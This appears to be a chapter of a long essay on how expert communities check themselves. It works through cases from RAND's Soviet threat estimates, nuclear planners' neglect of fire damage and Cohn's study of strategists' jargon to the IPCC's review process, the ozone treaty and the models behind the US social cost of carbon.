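RAND's strategists had their own reason to overestimate the Soviet threat. In 1956 they listed the times Soviet progress had surprised Americans, including the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the long-range Bear bomber, and concluded that intelligence tended to underestimate it. They also cited research on Pearl Harbor by Roberta Wohlstetter, a RAND historian who was married to Albert. Days before the attack, American staff officers had judged that Japan would think such an operation too risky. The lesson was fair, but it warned only against underestimating an enemy. A planner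 who always asks what the enemy could do at worst will find weak points in a defence, but will usually overestimate the threat if they treat the answer as a forecast.

### Leaving out the fire

A nuclear explosion destroys buildings mainly through blast and fire. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the historian and sociologist Lynn Eden asked why American war planners counted blast damage but ignored fire for more than half a century, although fire had done enormous damage at Hiroshima.

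The omission grows with the size of the weapon. The distance at which a blast reaches a given strength increases roughly with the cube root of the weapon's power. Heat spreads over the surface of an expanding sphere, so in clear air the distance at which it can start fires increases roughly with the square root. Make a bomb eight times as powerful and the blast reaches twice as far, but the heat reaches about 2.8 times as far. The area that the blast destroys is then four times as large, and the area exposed to enough heat for fires is eight times as large. Haze and cloud reduce the second figure. Even so, a rule that was tolerable for the Hiroshima bomb, at about 15 kilotons, would be badly wrong for a weapon of several hundred. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.)

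Eden's main example is a 300-kiloton weapon above the Pentagon. She concluded that it would start a single mass fire reaching roughly four miles in every direction, well beyond the distance at which planners would have counted severe blast damage to most buildings. For modern weapons, she argued, fire would often do much more damage than blast. Planners therefore overestimated the number and size of warheads they needed to destroy a given list of targets. Officials who relied on their figures also underestimated the damage each weapon would do to a city.

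The planners' defence was that nobody could predict fire, because it depends on the weather, what is inside the buildings and how far apart they are. For blast, engineers can calculate the pressure at a given distance and look up how much a type of building can withstand. This was a serious reason in the 1940s. Eden replied that a large nuclear weapon lights so many fires at once that they merge and make their own winds, so local conditions matter less than in an ordinary fire. Physicists could therefore, on Eden's account, predict fire damage about as well as blast damage.

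She traced the habit to the Second World War. American air doctrine favoured precise attacks on particular factories and bridges, where high explosive did the damage that mattered. After the war the Air Force's targeting staff drew on experts in structures and blast, and produced handbooks and rating systems that measured every target by the pressure needed to wreck it. The fire engineers who had helped to plan incendiary raids on German and Japanese cities had no comparable role. New analysts then learned from the handbooks to estimate damage by estimating blast.

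RAND's reports follow the same convention. In 1956 RAND rated aircraft, crews and bomb stores by the pressure they could withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi). RAND's *Measures to Protect Airbase Bulk Fuel Stocks* rates even tanks of aviation fuel this way, and puts the limit for an unprotected above-ground tank at about 8 psi. Leaving out fire did little harm for RAND's purpose, because parked bombers are so fragile that blast alone would wreck them at great distances. Counting fire could only have made the bases look more vulnerable. The omission mattered much more to planners choosing how many weapons to use against Soviet cities and industry.

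Of the four possible causes, this case best supports closeness, if that includes shared training and routine as well as friendship. The targeting staff had agreed on what counted as damage and checked only whether they had calculated the blast correctly, so their checks could not show that they were leaving out fire damage. Secrecy made the problem worse by keeping fire specialists away from the methods. Sponsor interest explains the case less well. Underestimating each weapon's damage did support demands for more weapons, but Eden found that the staff had inherited their way of working, and saw no sign that officials had planned the result.

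The main dissenter from the planners' neglect of fire was Harold Brode, a physicist who had made his name at RAND by calculating nuclear blast. From around 1980 he did government-funded work on methods for predicting fire, and the physicist Theodore Postol made a similar case in public. By the early 1990s the planners were close to adopting a method that included fire, but the government then dropped the work. Photographs had settled the missile gap within four years of Sputnik, whereas the evidence about fire dated from Hiroshima in 1945, and no new case was likely to force the planners to reconsider.

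### Learning the language

If a profession uses "damage" to mean blast damage, its members may stop noticing what the word leaves out. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) makes a broader version of this claim, based on Carol Cohn's time among people who studied and taught nuclear strategy. In the summer of 1984 she attended a two-week workshop as one of 48 college teachers, ten of them women. She then spent a year at the university centre that had run it, attending lectures, talking to analysts and interviewing graduate students at different stages of their training.

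Cohn found a private vocabulary full of abbreviations, euphemisms and sexual jokes. Its speakers called dead civilians "collateral damage" and a weapon that released less radiation a "clean bomb". She liked many of them and did not think the jokes revealed their motives. She asked what the language did to anyone who learned it, including herself. She reported that the more she used it, the less frightened she felt, and that she could discuss nuclear weapons for days without thinking about the people they would burn.

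She could not use the word "peace" at the centre, for example, without sounding like a naive activist. The nearest expert term was "strategic stability", which describes a balance between numbers and types of weapons. Without an accepted word for peace, someone who wanted to ask how the two countries might stop being enemies tended to ask instead which missiles would make a first strike less tempting.

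Another example comes from a 1985 magazine column by Charles Krauthammer. He imagined two countries with single-warhead missiles, where it takes two warheads to destroy one missile in its silo, and wrote that "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed". If each country has 1,000 missiles and the attacker fires all of them, it destroys 500 and has none left, while the victim still has 500. The claim makes sense as a comparison of arsenals and as a warning to the attacker, but a thousand nuclear warheads have exploded in the victim's country. Cohn concluded that the theory's reference point was weapons, so the comparison left out human deaths.

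She also objected to planning around what the Soviet Union could do instead of what it intended to do. In her view, people who ask only what it could do soon assume they know what it intends. The missile gap estimates went wrong in a very similar way.

When she asked well-informed questions in ordinary English, the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. When she used terms such as "escalation dominance", they gave her long and serious answers. This change in their behaviour is her most useful evidence, better than her impressions of what the words meant, because it suggests that the jargon helped to decide who was taken seriously. But this was one person's experience at one unnamed centre, which nobody repeated, and she had no other profession for comparison. Krauthammer, whose sentence is her most striking example, was a columnist and not one of the analysts she observed.

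Cohn's evidence also comes too late to judge RAND directly. By 1984 most of the theory was more than twenty years old and had passed to people who learned it in classrooms. But some of what she noticed does appear in RAND's 1956 report. It put bomber bases first and cities last in the order of a Soviet bomber attack, and noted in brackets that fallout from the attack on the bases "would kill millions of people in cities". That emphasis is fair in a report about whether bombers would survive, and the report also warned elsewhere of the enormous loss of American lives that could follow from reacting to a false alarm. RAND chose a narrow subject, whereas Cohn was describing people who had come to treat the narrow subject as the whole subject.

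Cohn herself doubted that the language mattered much to policy. She suspected that strategists' reasoning mostly served to justify decisions governments had made on other grounds. If so, the vocabulary still limits what experts can ask, but a better one would not have changed many decisions.

### Does every field need its jargon?

The obvious reply to criticism of the strategists' jargon is that all specialists use jargon, including those in AI safety. "Circular error probable" is a clumsy name for a precise measure of a missile's accuracy, the distance from the target within which half of the missiles land. Surgeons also use flat words for dreadful things, and few patients would want them to stop. Someone who refuses to learn the terms can't check RAND's calculations.

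Colleen Larkin, a researcher on nuclear politics at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, accepts part of this reply. In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited* (2025), she writes that any field has its own insider language, and that most people who work on nuclear weapons want to make war less likely. When she first read Cohn as an undergraduate in 2016, she saw the vocabulary as a challenge. She has since become fluent in it, and now feels more sympathy for the officials who have to use these ideas to make decisions.

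But Larkin agrees with Cohn that learning the language changes how people think. In her account, a newcomer has to speak it to get into the field, and "with entry comes a particular way of thinking". She has caught herself losing patience with people from other policy areas who recoil from the jargon and fall silent in meetings, and she blames her own training. Like Cohn's, this is one person's testimony, but it carries some weight because Larkin had read Cohn's warning before she entered the field and it still happened to her.

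The exchange suggests that useful jargon, unlike the harmful kind, can be translated into plain words with nothing missing, as "circular error probable" can. "Damage" in the targeting handbooks failed this test because it left out fire, which a fire engineer would have assumed it included. "Limited nuclear war" is a harder case. Cohn pointed out that the models behind the phrase assume calm leaders who know exactly what has hit them and whose orders still get through. Someone who does not know this may think "limited" describes how such a war would go. Larkin, after years in the field, still asks what a limited nuclear war would look like.

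## What checks does the UN climate panel place on its own experts?

Few of RAND's readers could check its Soviet missile numbers, because the evidence was secret. Climate scientists work mostly with published data, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses their work for governments, publishes even the objections to its drafts. Two UN agencies set up the IPCC in 1988, and it now has 195 member states. It does no research of its own. Every five to seven years, its unpaid authors assess the literature in three volumes, on physical science (Working Group I), impacts and adaptation (Working Group II), and mitigation, or ways to limit warming (Working Group III). A shorter synthesis follows.

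### From outline to summary

The procedures that the IPCC (2013) still uses divide the work into seven steps:

1. Invited experts draft an outline, and the member governments agree on it.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The Bureau, a committee that the governments elect, chooses among them and may add others. It has to aim for a range of views, a balance of regions and sexes, and a mixture of IPCC veterans and newcomers.
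3. The authors write a first draft, in which they must identify rival views that have significant scientific support. Outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment.
4. Governments and experts comment on a second draft.
5. Two to four review editors for each chapter, who have neither written nor reviewed it, check that the authors have considered the comments.
6. Governments comment in writing on the Summary for Policymakers, and their delegates then approve it line by line at a meeting with the authors. They accept the chapters as a whole, without discussing each line.
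7. The IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

The review is open to almost anyone with relevant knowledge, because reviewers declare their own expertise when they register. They sent a very large number of comments on the Sixth Assessment, published between 2021 and 2023. The IPCC gives the number received in each round for the physical science and impacts reports.

| Round | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation |
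|---|---|---|
| First draft, experts | 23,462 | 16,348 |
| Second draft, experts and governments | 51,387 | 40,293 |
| Final round, governments | 3,158 | 5,777 |
| Total | 78,007 | 62,418 |

The Climate Service Center's *IPCC AR6 made easy* gives 59,212 comments for the mitigation volume, which had 278 authors, and the total for the three working group volumes is almost 200,000. In Working Group I, 1,891 expert reviewers commented on the work of 234 authors and review editors, about eight reviewers per author or editor. The IPCC's *Preface* to the impacts volume lists more than 1,600 expert reviewers and 51 governments.

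These figures measure how much criticism arrived, but not how much of it changed the text. Authors decide how to answer each comment, and a reviewer who dislikes the answer can appeal only to the review editors. But the panel publishes the comments and responses, so outsiders can later see which warnings the authors ignored.

According to the IPCC, 63% of Working Group I's authors for the Sixth Assessment were new to its process. Some of these newcomers may have worked with the other authors for twenty years, so the high turnover is weaker evidence of openness than it looks. Outsiders have the least say at the beginning and the end, when governments settle the outline and the summary.

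### What governments can change

Governments can influence a report before anyone writes it. The chapter *Governmental Approval* in *A Critical Assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2022), a book of scholarly essays, describes how some countries have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" in report outlines. Oil producers wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change.

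At the final meeting, authors make sure that the summary stays consistent with the chapters, so delegates can delete or soften a finding more easily than they can invent one. In 2014 the Harvard economist Robert Stavins, who had helped to lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had removed about three-quarters of the summary's text on his subject, and suggested calling the result a "Summary *by* Policymakers". The chapter itself remained, though few ministers read the chapters.

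No government can easily disown an IPCC summary that its own delegates approved. The International AI Safety Report, which people often compare with the IPCC's reports, leaves the final wording to its writers, so it does not bind governments in this way.

The Seventh Assessment shows how much governments can obstruct. Its authors are more varied than before. In August 2025 the Bureau appointed 664 experts from 3,771 nominees, and 51% came from developing countries and economies in transition, up from 44% last time (IPCC, 2025). *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) counted authors by where they work and put the global south's share at 42%, also a record.

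But governments have not agreed when the three volumes should appear. The dispute concerns the "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in November 2028. Keating's *Q&A* (2026) traces the deadlock to January 2024. The meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was the sixth in a row to end without agreement, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), and the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called it a "profound disappointment". *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables still under consideration. All four schedule the physical science volume for April or May 2028, but they differ on the dates for the impacts and mitigation volumes, which bear most directly on who should cut emissions and who should pay.

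Small island states, the poorest countries and many rich ones want everything finished in 2028. Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026) names Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya among the countries that resist, which argue that haste would harm scientific rigour and shut out poorer countries. The argument is reasonable from Kenya, whose scientists have fewer resources and do IPCC work without pay. It also suits oil exporters, and the public record does not show whether they make it out of concern for rigour and inclusion or to protect their oil interests.

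Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until March. Skea had said the reports could arrive in time only if governments settled the dates by the end of 2026. The panel is also short of money. Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) calls the United States its biggest funder, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered an American withdrawal. When the IPCC announced that its work would go on, Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, called the press release "misleading" because the work would continue under very difficult conditions.

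### Saying how sure they are

IPCC authors have to express uncertainty in fixed terms. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%. Where they cannot justify a probability, they give a level of confidence, from very low to very high, based on how strong and consistent the evidence is.

| Assessment | Conclusion on human influence |
|---|---|
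| 1990 | The warming so far could be mostly natural |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the past 50 years |
| 2007 | Very likely |
| 2013 | Human influence is extremely likely to be the dominant cause |
| 2021 | Human influence on warming is unequivocal |

The agreement took three decades and grew as the evidence did.

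However, the confidence scale treats agreement among studies as a reason for confidence, even though studies can agree because they use the same model or data. To avoid the mistake of the volunteers who took copied guesses for separate evidence, a reader would need to know how many of the studies are independent.

### Rival records and scored forecasts

This worry is less serious in physical climate science because several groups measure the same things separately. Two American agencies and a British team keep long records of global surface temperature. In 2010 the physicist Richard Muller, who doubted these records, started a new one called Berkeley Earth. Part of its money came from a foundation of the industrialist Charles Koch, who funded opposition to climate policy. Muller's group found nearly the same warming on land as the others.

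Rival scientists also caught an error in the opposite direction. For years John Christy and Roy Spencer, two Alabama scientists who doubted that warming was dangerous, published a satellite record that showed little warming in the lower atmosphere. In 2005 Carl Mears and Frank Wentz, who ran a competing record, showed that the pair had wrongly corrected for drift in the time of day at which the satellites took measurements. Christy and Spencer accepted the point and raised their published warming trend by roughly 40%, which is good evidence that the field was open.

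Experts can also be tested on their forecasts. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten matched the observations within the margins of error.

A projection can be wrong because the model gets the climate's response wrong or because the modeller misjudges how much greenhouse gas people will emit. Hausfather and colleagues separated these errors by dividing the warming by the forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by gases and other influences. Suppose a model predicts 0.3°C of warming per decade from an extra 0.6 watts per square metre, and the real figures are 0.2°C and 0.4 watts. The forecast was 50% too high, but both pairs of figures give 0.5°C per watt, so the model got the climate's response right.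 On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with what happened. James Hansen's middle scenario of 1988 ran too warm mainly because he assumed more methane and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) than the atmosphere ended up containing.

Climate scientists did the study, but anyone can repeat its comparison with public data. The comparison covers only the global average temperature, and accurate forecasts of that are weak evidence that forecasts of regional rainfall or ice sheet behaviour are accurate. The mitigation volume is harder to check for accuracy, because it depends on a few economic models of futures that governments are supposed to choose.

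### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The IPCC's most embarrassing error appeared in its 2007 impacts volume. The chapter on Asia gave a "very high" likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate, and stated that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by then.

The passage contradicted itself, because glaciers that had disappeared could not still cover 100,000 square kilometres. A few lines earlier, the chapter had given the area of the Himalayan glaciers as about three million hectares, or 30,000 square kilometres. The larger figures seem to come from a 1996 report by the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov, which covered all glaciers outside the polar regions and gave the date as 2350.

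The 2035 date came from a report by the environmental group WWF. WWF had taken it from a 1999 article in *New Scientist*, which reported the views of an Indian glaciologist, Syed Hasnain. None of them had published a calculation that others could check. Graham Cogley, a Canadian glaciologist, and three colleagues later calculated that to disappear by 2035, the glaciers would have had to lose ice 25 times as fast after 1999 as in the previous four decades.

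Reviewers noticed problems with the claim. Japan's government asked how certain it was. David Saltz, an Israeli ecologist, pointed out that the glaciers were predicted to vanish in one sentence and to shrink in the next. Hayley Fowler, a British hydrologist, supplied references to research on growing glaciers in the region, and the authors replied that they could not get hold of the research. The text was published almost unchanged. Line-by-line approval did not help, because the claim was not in the summary.

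The panel's leading glacier specialists were in Working Group I, whose volume made no such claim, while people from other fields wrote the passage in the Asia chapter. Georg Kaser, one of the specialists, said afterwards that he had warned of the mistake in 2006, too late to change the text. Close ties therefore do not explain this failure, and better contact between the two groups would probably have caught the mistake.

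Outside scientists exposed the error in late 2009, weeks after hackers released climate scientists' emails, and the IPCC admitted it in January 2010. Rajendra Pachauri, the chairman at the time, had at first called an Indian government paper that questioned the rapid melting "voodoo science". The IPCC took almost three years from publication to correct the error, even though the passage, its source and the reviewers' objections were open to inspection.

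The UN and the IPCC then invited the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review how the panel worked. Its report of August 2010 found the process successful overall and recommended changes, including these:

- Review editors should use their authority to make authors answer the most important objections.
- Authors should follow stricter rules for sources that have not had peer review.
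- Authors should assign a probability only where they have enough evidence, since some statements in the 2007 impacts volume claimed high confidence on very little.
- The panel should adopt a policy on conflicts of interest.
- An executive committee should run the panel between meetings, with some members from outside climate science.

Hicks and Ward write in a guide to the panel's procedures that it made several improvements as a result. At a meeting in Kampala, the IPCC (2011) revised its rules on review and the approval of summaries, and it now has a conflict of interest policy and a fixed procedure for handling suspected errors. It also created the executive committee, but filled it with its own office-holders and rejected the rule that would have included outsiders.

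### Do the experts play things down?

The glacier claim was alarmist, but some scholars think the panel usually understates the danger. In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argue that scientists lean towards less alarming estimates because they prize restraint and moderation, and fear for their credibility if a dramatic forecast fails.

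Sea level is the best evidence for critics who say the panel understates risks. Satellites measured a rise of about 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006, while the IPCC's central projection from 2001 was less than 2. In 2007 the panel projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but this excluded any rapid acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because its experts could not agree on how to estimate it. A reader who saw only the range would have been falsely reassured. The panel handled this better in its Sixth Assessment, which gave a likely range and stated that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high.

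The case for a general bias toward low predictions is weaker. Brysse and colleagues chose their examples, and they admit that the IPCC has sometimes predicted too much change. Between 1998 and 2012 the surface warmed more slowly than in 111 of the 114 model runs that the 2013 report examined. In Hausfather's test, some of the projections that missed were too warm and others too cool. A forecast can also be low for reasons other than caution. The sea-level projections may have been low because glaciologists did not yet understand how ice sheets break up.

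The direction of error may also depend on the subject. Physical scientists who must agree on a number may leave out the most alarming possibilities, while authors who must list risks may leave out beneficial effects. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency checked the 2007 volume's main conclusions on regional impacts and found no error that undermined them, but it also found that the summary concentrated on harmful effects without making this choice clear.

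### Why ozone was different

Haas's own example of experts succeeding was the protection of the ozone layer, which screens out harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas's case study for the 1992 issue, describes how atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials at the UN's environment agency and in Washington pressed for controls. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, and by 1992 governments had agreed to end almost all of it by 1996. Every country has since joined, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

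However, the experts' models predicted only a slow ozone loss of a few per cent. The models lacked chemical reactions that take place on ice clouds in the polar winter. In 1985 three British scientists, using an old type of ground instrument, reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. NASA's satellite had recorded the same low values, but its data-processing software had flagged them as probable errors.

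The timing is also a problem for Haas's account, since governments signed the protocol before scientists had shown that CFCs caused the ozone hole. Karen Litfin argues in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that officials won because of how they presented uncertain knowledge against the background of the unexplained hole, not because they could point to a settled consensus. Scientists reached firm agreement in March 1988, and within two weeks DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it would stop making them.

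Expert agreement on climate is at least as strong as on ozone, yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1990. One difference is cost. CFCs came from a small number of chemical companies, some of which could expect to sell the substitutes, whereas fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, compared official and academic estimates for the United States in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). In these estimates, the ozone treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, and the country would have gained even by acting alone. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gases, would cost it about $325 billion and bring $12 billion in benefits. The climate figures depend on economic models with disputed assumptions, but the gap is so wide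 that American leaders could treat the two problems differently without being cynical.

This fits Haas's theory better than it might seem to, because the theory depends on governments being uncertain about their own interests. In the 1980s few governments had a settled view about CFCs, so scientists could help them form one. Oil exporters have never been in doubt about what a fall in oil use would cost them. The IPCC has influenced governments' goals more than their actions. Keating notes that analysts credit its 2013–14 reports with informing the Paris goal of holding warming well below 2°C, but each country decides its own emissions cuts.

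Haas later drew a different lesson, arguing in *When Does Power Listen to Truth?* (2004) that experts influence governments most when they develop their knowledge independently, and that governments controlled the IPCC too closely. The scientists who assess ozone for the Montreal Protocol do not need delegates to approve their summaries line by line, and a separate panel, which includes engineers from industry, advises on whether substitutes work. The ozone example is a good argument for independence, but cause and effect may run the other way, since governments had less reason to control a panel whose advice would cost them little.

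## How did a few climate-economy models come to set policy conventions?

Integrated assessment models combine the economy, energy use and climate in a computer model to compare policies. Officials and the IPCC use them to estimate what a tonne of carbon dioxide will cost the people of 2200, or to find the cheapest way to hold warming to 2°C. Nobody can check these answers against measurements, as they can with an old temperature forecast. Two policy conventions grew out of the models. American regulators put a central price on the harm done by a tonne of carbon dioxide, and governments came to expect that the world would remove billions of tonnes from the air later this century.

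### Two kinds of model

Cost-benefit models are small, and one or two people wrote each of the best-known ones. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, presented DICE in 1990. Chris Hope of Cambridge developed PAGE in 1991 for European officials, and the Dutch economist Richard Tol began FUND at about the same time. These models start from a forecast of population, income and emissions, then calculate how much carbon dioxide stays in the air, how much it warms the planet, and how much income is lost as a result. A user can compare that loss with the cost of cutting emissions to judge how much warming is worth preventing.

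Process models are much larger and represent power stations, vehicles, farmland and forests. Teams of modellers at institutes maintain them. Most of these models leave out climate damage. The user sets a limit on warming or emissions, and the model calculates the cheapest way to stay within it. The scenarios in the IPCC's mitigation volume come mainly from process models.

### One price for a tonne

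American agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations. In 2008 a federal appeals court sent a fuel economy rule back to the Department of Transportation, which had put no value on cutting carbon dioxide. The court said the value was "certainly not zero". Agencies then came up with very different figures. One Transportation proposal assumed $7 a tonne and counted only harm inside the United States, while the Environmental Protection Agency had preliminary worldwide values of $40 and $68. According to Moyer and Weisbach, the White House budget office brought together officials from 12 agencies in 2009 to make the analyses consistent.

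The group had to estimate the social cost of carbon, the money value of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) explains the method. Analysts ran DICE, PAGE and FUND with a forecast of emissions, then ran them again with a little extra carbon in one year. For each year, they subtracted the damage in the first run from the damage in the second. They then applied a discount rate, a yearly percentage that marks down future losses, and added up the results. All three models used the same range for the climate's sensitivity, five forecasts of population, income and emissions, and three discount rates. The group left the rest, including the damage estimates, as the developers had written it.

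Three models, five forecasts and three rates gave 45 sets of results, which the group called "clearly too many" for a regulator to use. It gave every model and forecast equal weight and averaged them. Averaging the published results over the five forecasts shows what each model contributed, in 2007 dollars per tonne emitted in 2010:

| Discount rate | DICE | PAGE | FUND | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
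| 5% | $9.0 | $6.5 | −$1.4 | $4.7 |
| 3% | $28.3 | $29.9 | $6.0 | $21.4 |
| 2.5% | $42.2 | $49.4 | $13.6 | $35.1 |

The official figures were $5, $21 and $35, plus $65 to allow for unexpectedly bad outcomes. The central figure, $21, was an equally weighted average of three models. Two gave almost $30 and the third, FUND, gave $6. FUND was lower partly because Tol assumed that people would adapt well and that carbon dioxide would help crops grow. At a 5% discount rate, it even showed a slight net benefit from an extra tonne. The officials had no good grounds for preferring one model, so equal weights were defensible, but they averaged over a real disagreement instead of resolving it.

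The agreement between DICE and PAGE is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Hope designed PAGE to cover the range of damage estimates already in the literature, including Nordhaus's.

Johnson and Hope (2012) point out that the group asked agencies to consider the full range of estimates and did not require them to use any particular one. Still, one estimate was labelled "central", and critics and defenders mostly argued about that one. Hope, whose own model made up a third of the average, calculated with Johnson that other reasonable choices about discounting and about losses in poor countries would make the central estimate between 2.6 and more than 12 times as large.

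### What is a future dollar worth?

Most of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide comes decades or centuries after someone emits it. The discount rate therefore matters more than almost anything else in the calculation. Here is what $1,000 of damage in 100 years is worth today:

| Yearly discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|
| 7% | $1 |
| 5% | $8 |
| 3% | $52 |
| 2% | $138 |
| 1.4% | $249 |

The present value of $1,000 a century from now is $1,000 divided by the 100th power of one plus the discount rate. That divisor is about 19 at a 3% rate and about 4 at 1.4%.

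Economists often derive the rate from a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The term δ (delta) measures how much less people care about a benefit merely because it comes later, and η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer. If η is 1, a 1% rise in income is worth the same to a poor person as to a rich one, and if η is 2, it is worth less to the rich person. A high η combined with steady growth gives a high discount rate, because future people are assumed to be rich enough to bear their own losses.

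In 2006 Nicholas Stern, a British economist, reviewed climate policy for his government and called for deep, early cuts in emissions. He saw no moral reason to count people for less because they are born later, so he set δ at 0.1%, only enough to allow for the chance that humanity might not survive. With η at 1 and growth of 1.3%, his discount rate was 1.4%. Nordhaus used 1.5% for δ and 2 for η, which gives 4.1% with Stern's growth figure and 5.5% with the more usual 2% growth. At those rates, the same $1,000 would be worth $18 or $5.

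Nordhaus thought that the discount rate should match what people earn on their savings. If ordinary investments return 5% or 6% a year, a society that spends the money on a climate project returning 1.4% leaves its grandchildren poorer than if it had made those investments. To test how much of Stern's conclusion depended on discounting, he put Stern's δ and η into DICE, and the best carbon tax for 2015 rose about tenfold. When he kept the low δ but raised η until the interest rate matched the market again, the tax fell back almost to where it had started.

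Stern's low discount rate had awkward consequences too. The interagency group noted that over 90% of his expected damage fell after 2200. Stern himself wrote in 2008 that there was a case for a higher η, and values of 1.5 to 2 would have raised his rate to between 2% and 2.7%. But Nordhaus's reliance on market rates has an ethical problem, because people in 2200 cannot lend or borrow in today's markets and nobody has promised to save the extra returns for them.

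The officials leaned towards market rates and chose 3% as their central rate, which matched existing White House guidance, while acknowledging the "deeply normative" side of the question. The wider profession was moving towards lower rates. Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 economists who had published on discounting, and reported in *Discounting Disentangled* (2018) that the median recommendation was 2%, a rate more than three-quarters of them found acceptable. Economists had disagreed sharply in public and narrowed their differences, which a group merely protecting its members' habits would probably not have done.

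### A thin basis for the damage

Economists have had much less success with the other main component, the damage function, which converts degrees of warming into lost income. In DICE, damage rises with the square of the warming. Nordhaus set the size of the loss from studies of moderate warming, around 2.5°C, and extended the curve to higher temperatures.

Suppose warming of 2.5°C costs 1.7% of world income, about the loss in the 2007 version of DICE. If damage grows in proportion to warming, 5°C costs 3.4%. If it grows with the square of warming, 5°C costs 6.8%, and with the cube, 13.6%. All three curves agree at 2.5°C, and economists have no data from a world 5°C warmer, so PAGE lets the power vary between 1 and 3. In the 2007 version of DICE, the world loses half its income only at almost 19°C of warming, although much of the planet would be too hot for people to live in long before then.

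Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013) that the damage functions had no real foundation in theory or data, and that the models gave no useful information about catastrophe, the outcome that matters most. He called them "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". He objected partly because the models looked precise, which could persuade officials that somebody knew the answer. He did not oppose a carbon price, and suggested asking experts directly about the chance of disaster.

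The officials had conceded much of this in 2010, when they wrote that they had found no better way to estimate damage "short of launching our own research program". The best defence of the models is the court's argument that an agency that refuses to use a poor estimate will in practice use zero. That justifies having some number, but not leaving the damage estimates to three developers for so long. When the officials updated the figure in 2013, they used the newest versions of the same three models and accepted whatever changes the developers had made.

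### The 2023 figure and the American retreat

In 2017 the National Academies of Sciences recommended splitting the calculation into four parts (people and emissions, climate, damage, and discounting) so that specialists could work on each. The EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) followed this advice and dropped all three old models. It averaged three newer damage estimates. The Climate Impact Lab, a research group, produced one using data from within countries. Another came from Resources for the Future (RFF), a Washington research institute, and the third combined the results of many published studies. The central starting discount rate fell to 2%, and the central figure for 2020 became $190, against $51 under the old method. The figure was $120 at a starting rate of 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%.

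National Review's *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (2023) criticized EPA for finding about three times as much damage per tonne while forecasting less than a third of the emissions. The question is fair, because an extra tonne does more harm on a hotter planet. But the damage per tonne also depends on the discount rate and on how much each degree of warming costs. The old method gave $76 a tonne at a 2.5% rate, and the new one gave $120 from the same starting rate, so better damage and climate estimates raised the figure by more than half despite the lower emissions. Reducing the rate to 2% accounts for most of the remaining increase.

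The new method used far more data but drew on a circle of experts that was not much wider. Resources for the Future (RFF) supplied the forecasts of population, income and emissions, as well as one of the damage models. Its president, Richard Newell, had led the National Academies' committee with Maureen Cropper, an economist and RFF fellow, and he helped develop the discounting method that EPA adopted. Cropper was then one of EPA's outside reviewers, and EPA (2023) published her judgment that the report was a "huge advance". RFF's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* praised the report as the best available science. These ties were public, EPA printed every reviewer's comments with its answers, and other reviewers had no such role. Still, people from one institute helped write the criteria, build the estimate and judge the result.

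Politicians have since changed the social cost of carbon more than economists have. President Trump disbanded the interagency group in 2017. His officials counted only damage in the United States and applied discount rates of 3% and 7%, which cut the figure to a few dollars. President Biden restored the group in 2021, and Trump disbanded it again on his first day back in office in January 2025. His order, as quoted in the White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154 Entitled Unleashing American Energy* (2025), criticizes the calculation for "logical deficiencies" and "politicization". The memo tells agencies to limit their use of considerations that the law does not require. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves 'Social Cost of Carbon' Metric* interprets this as ending the metric's use in regulation except where the law requires it.

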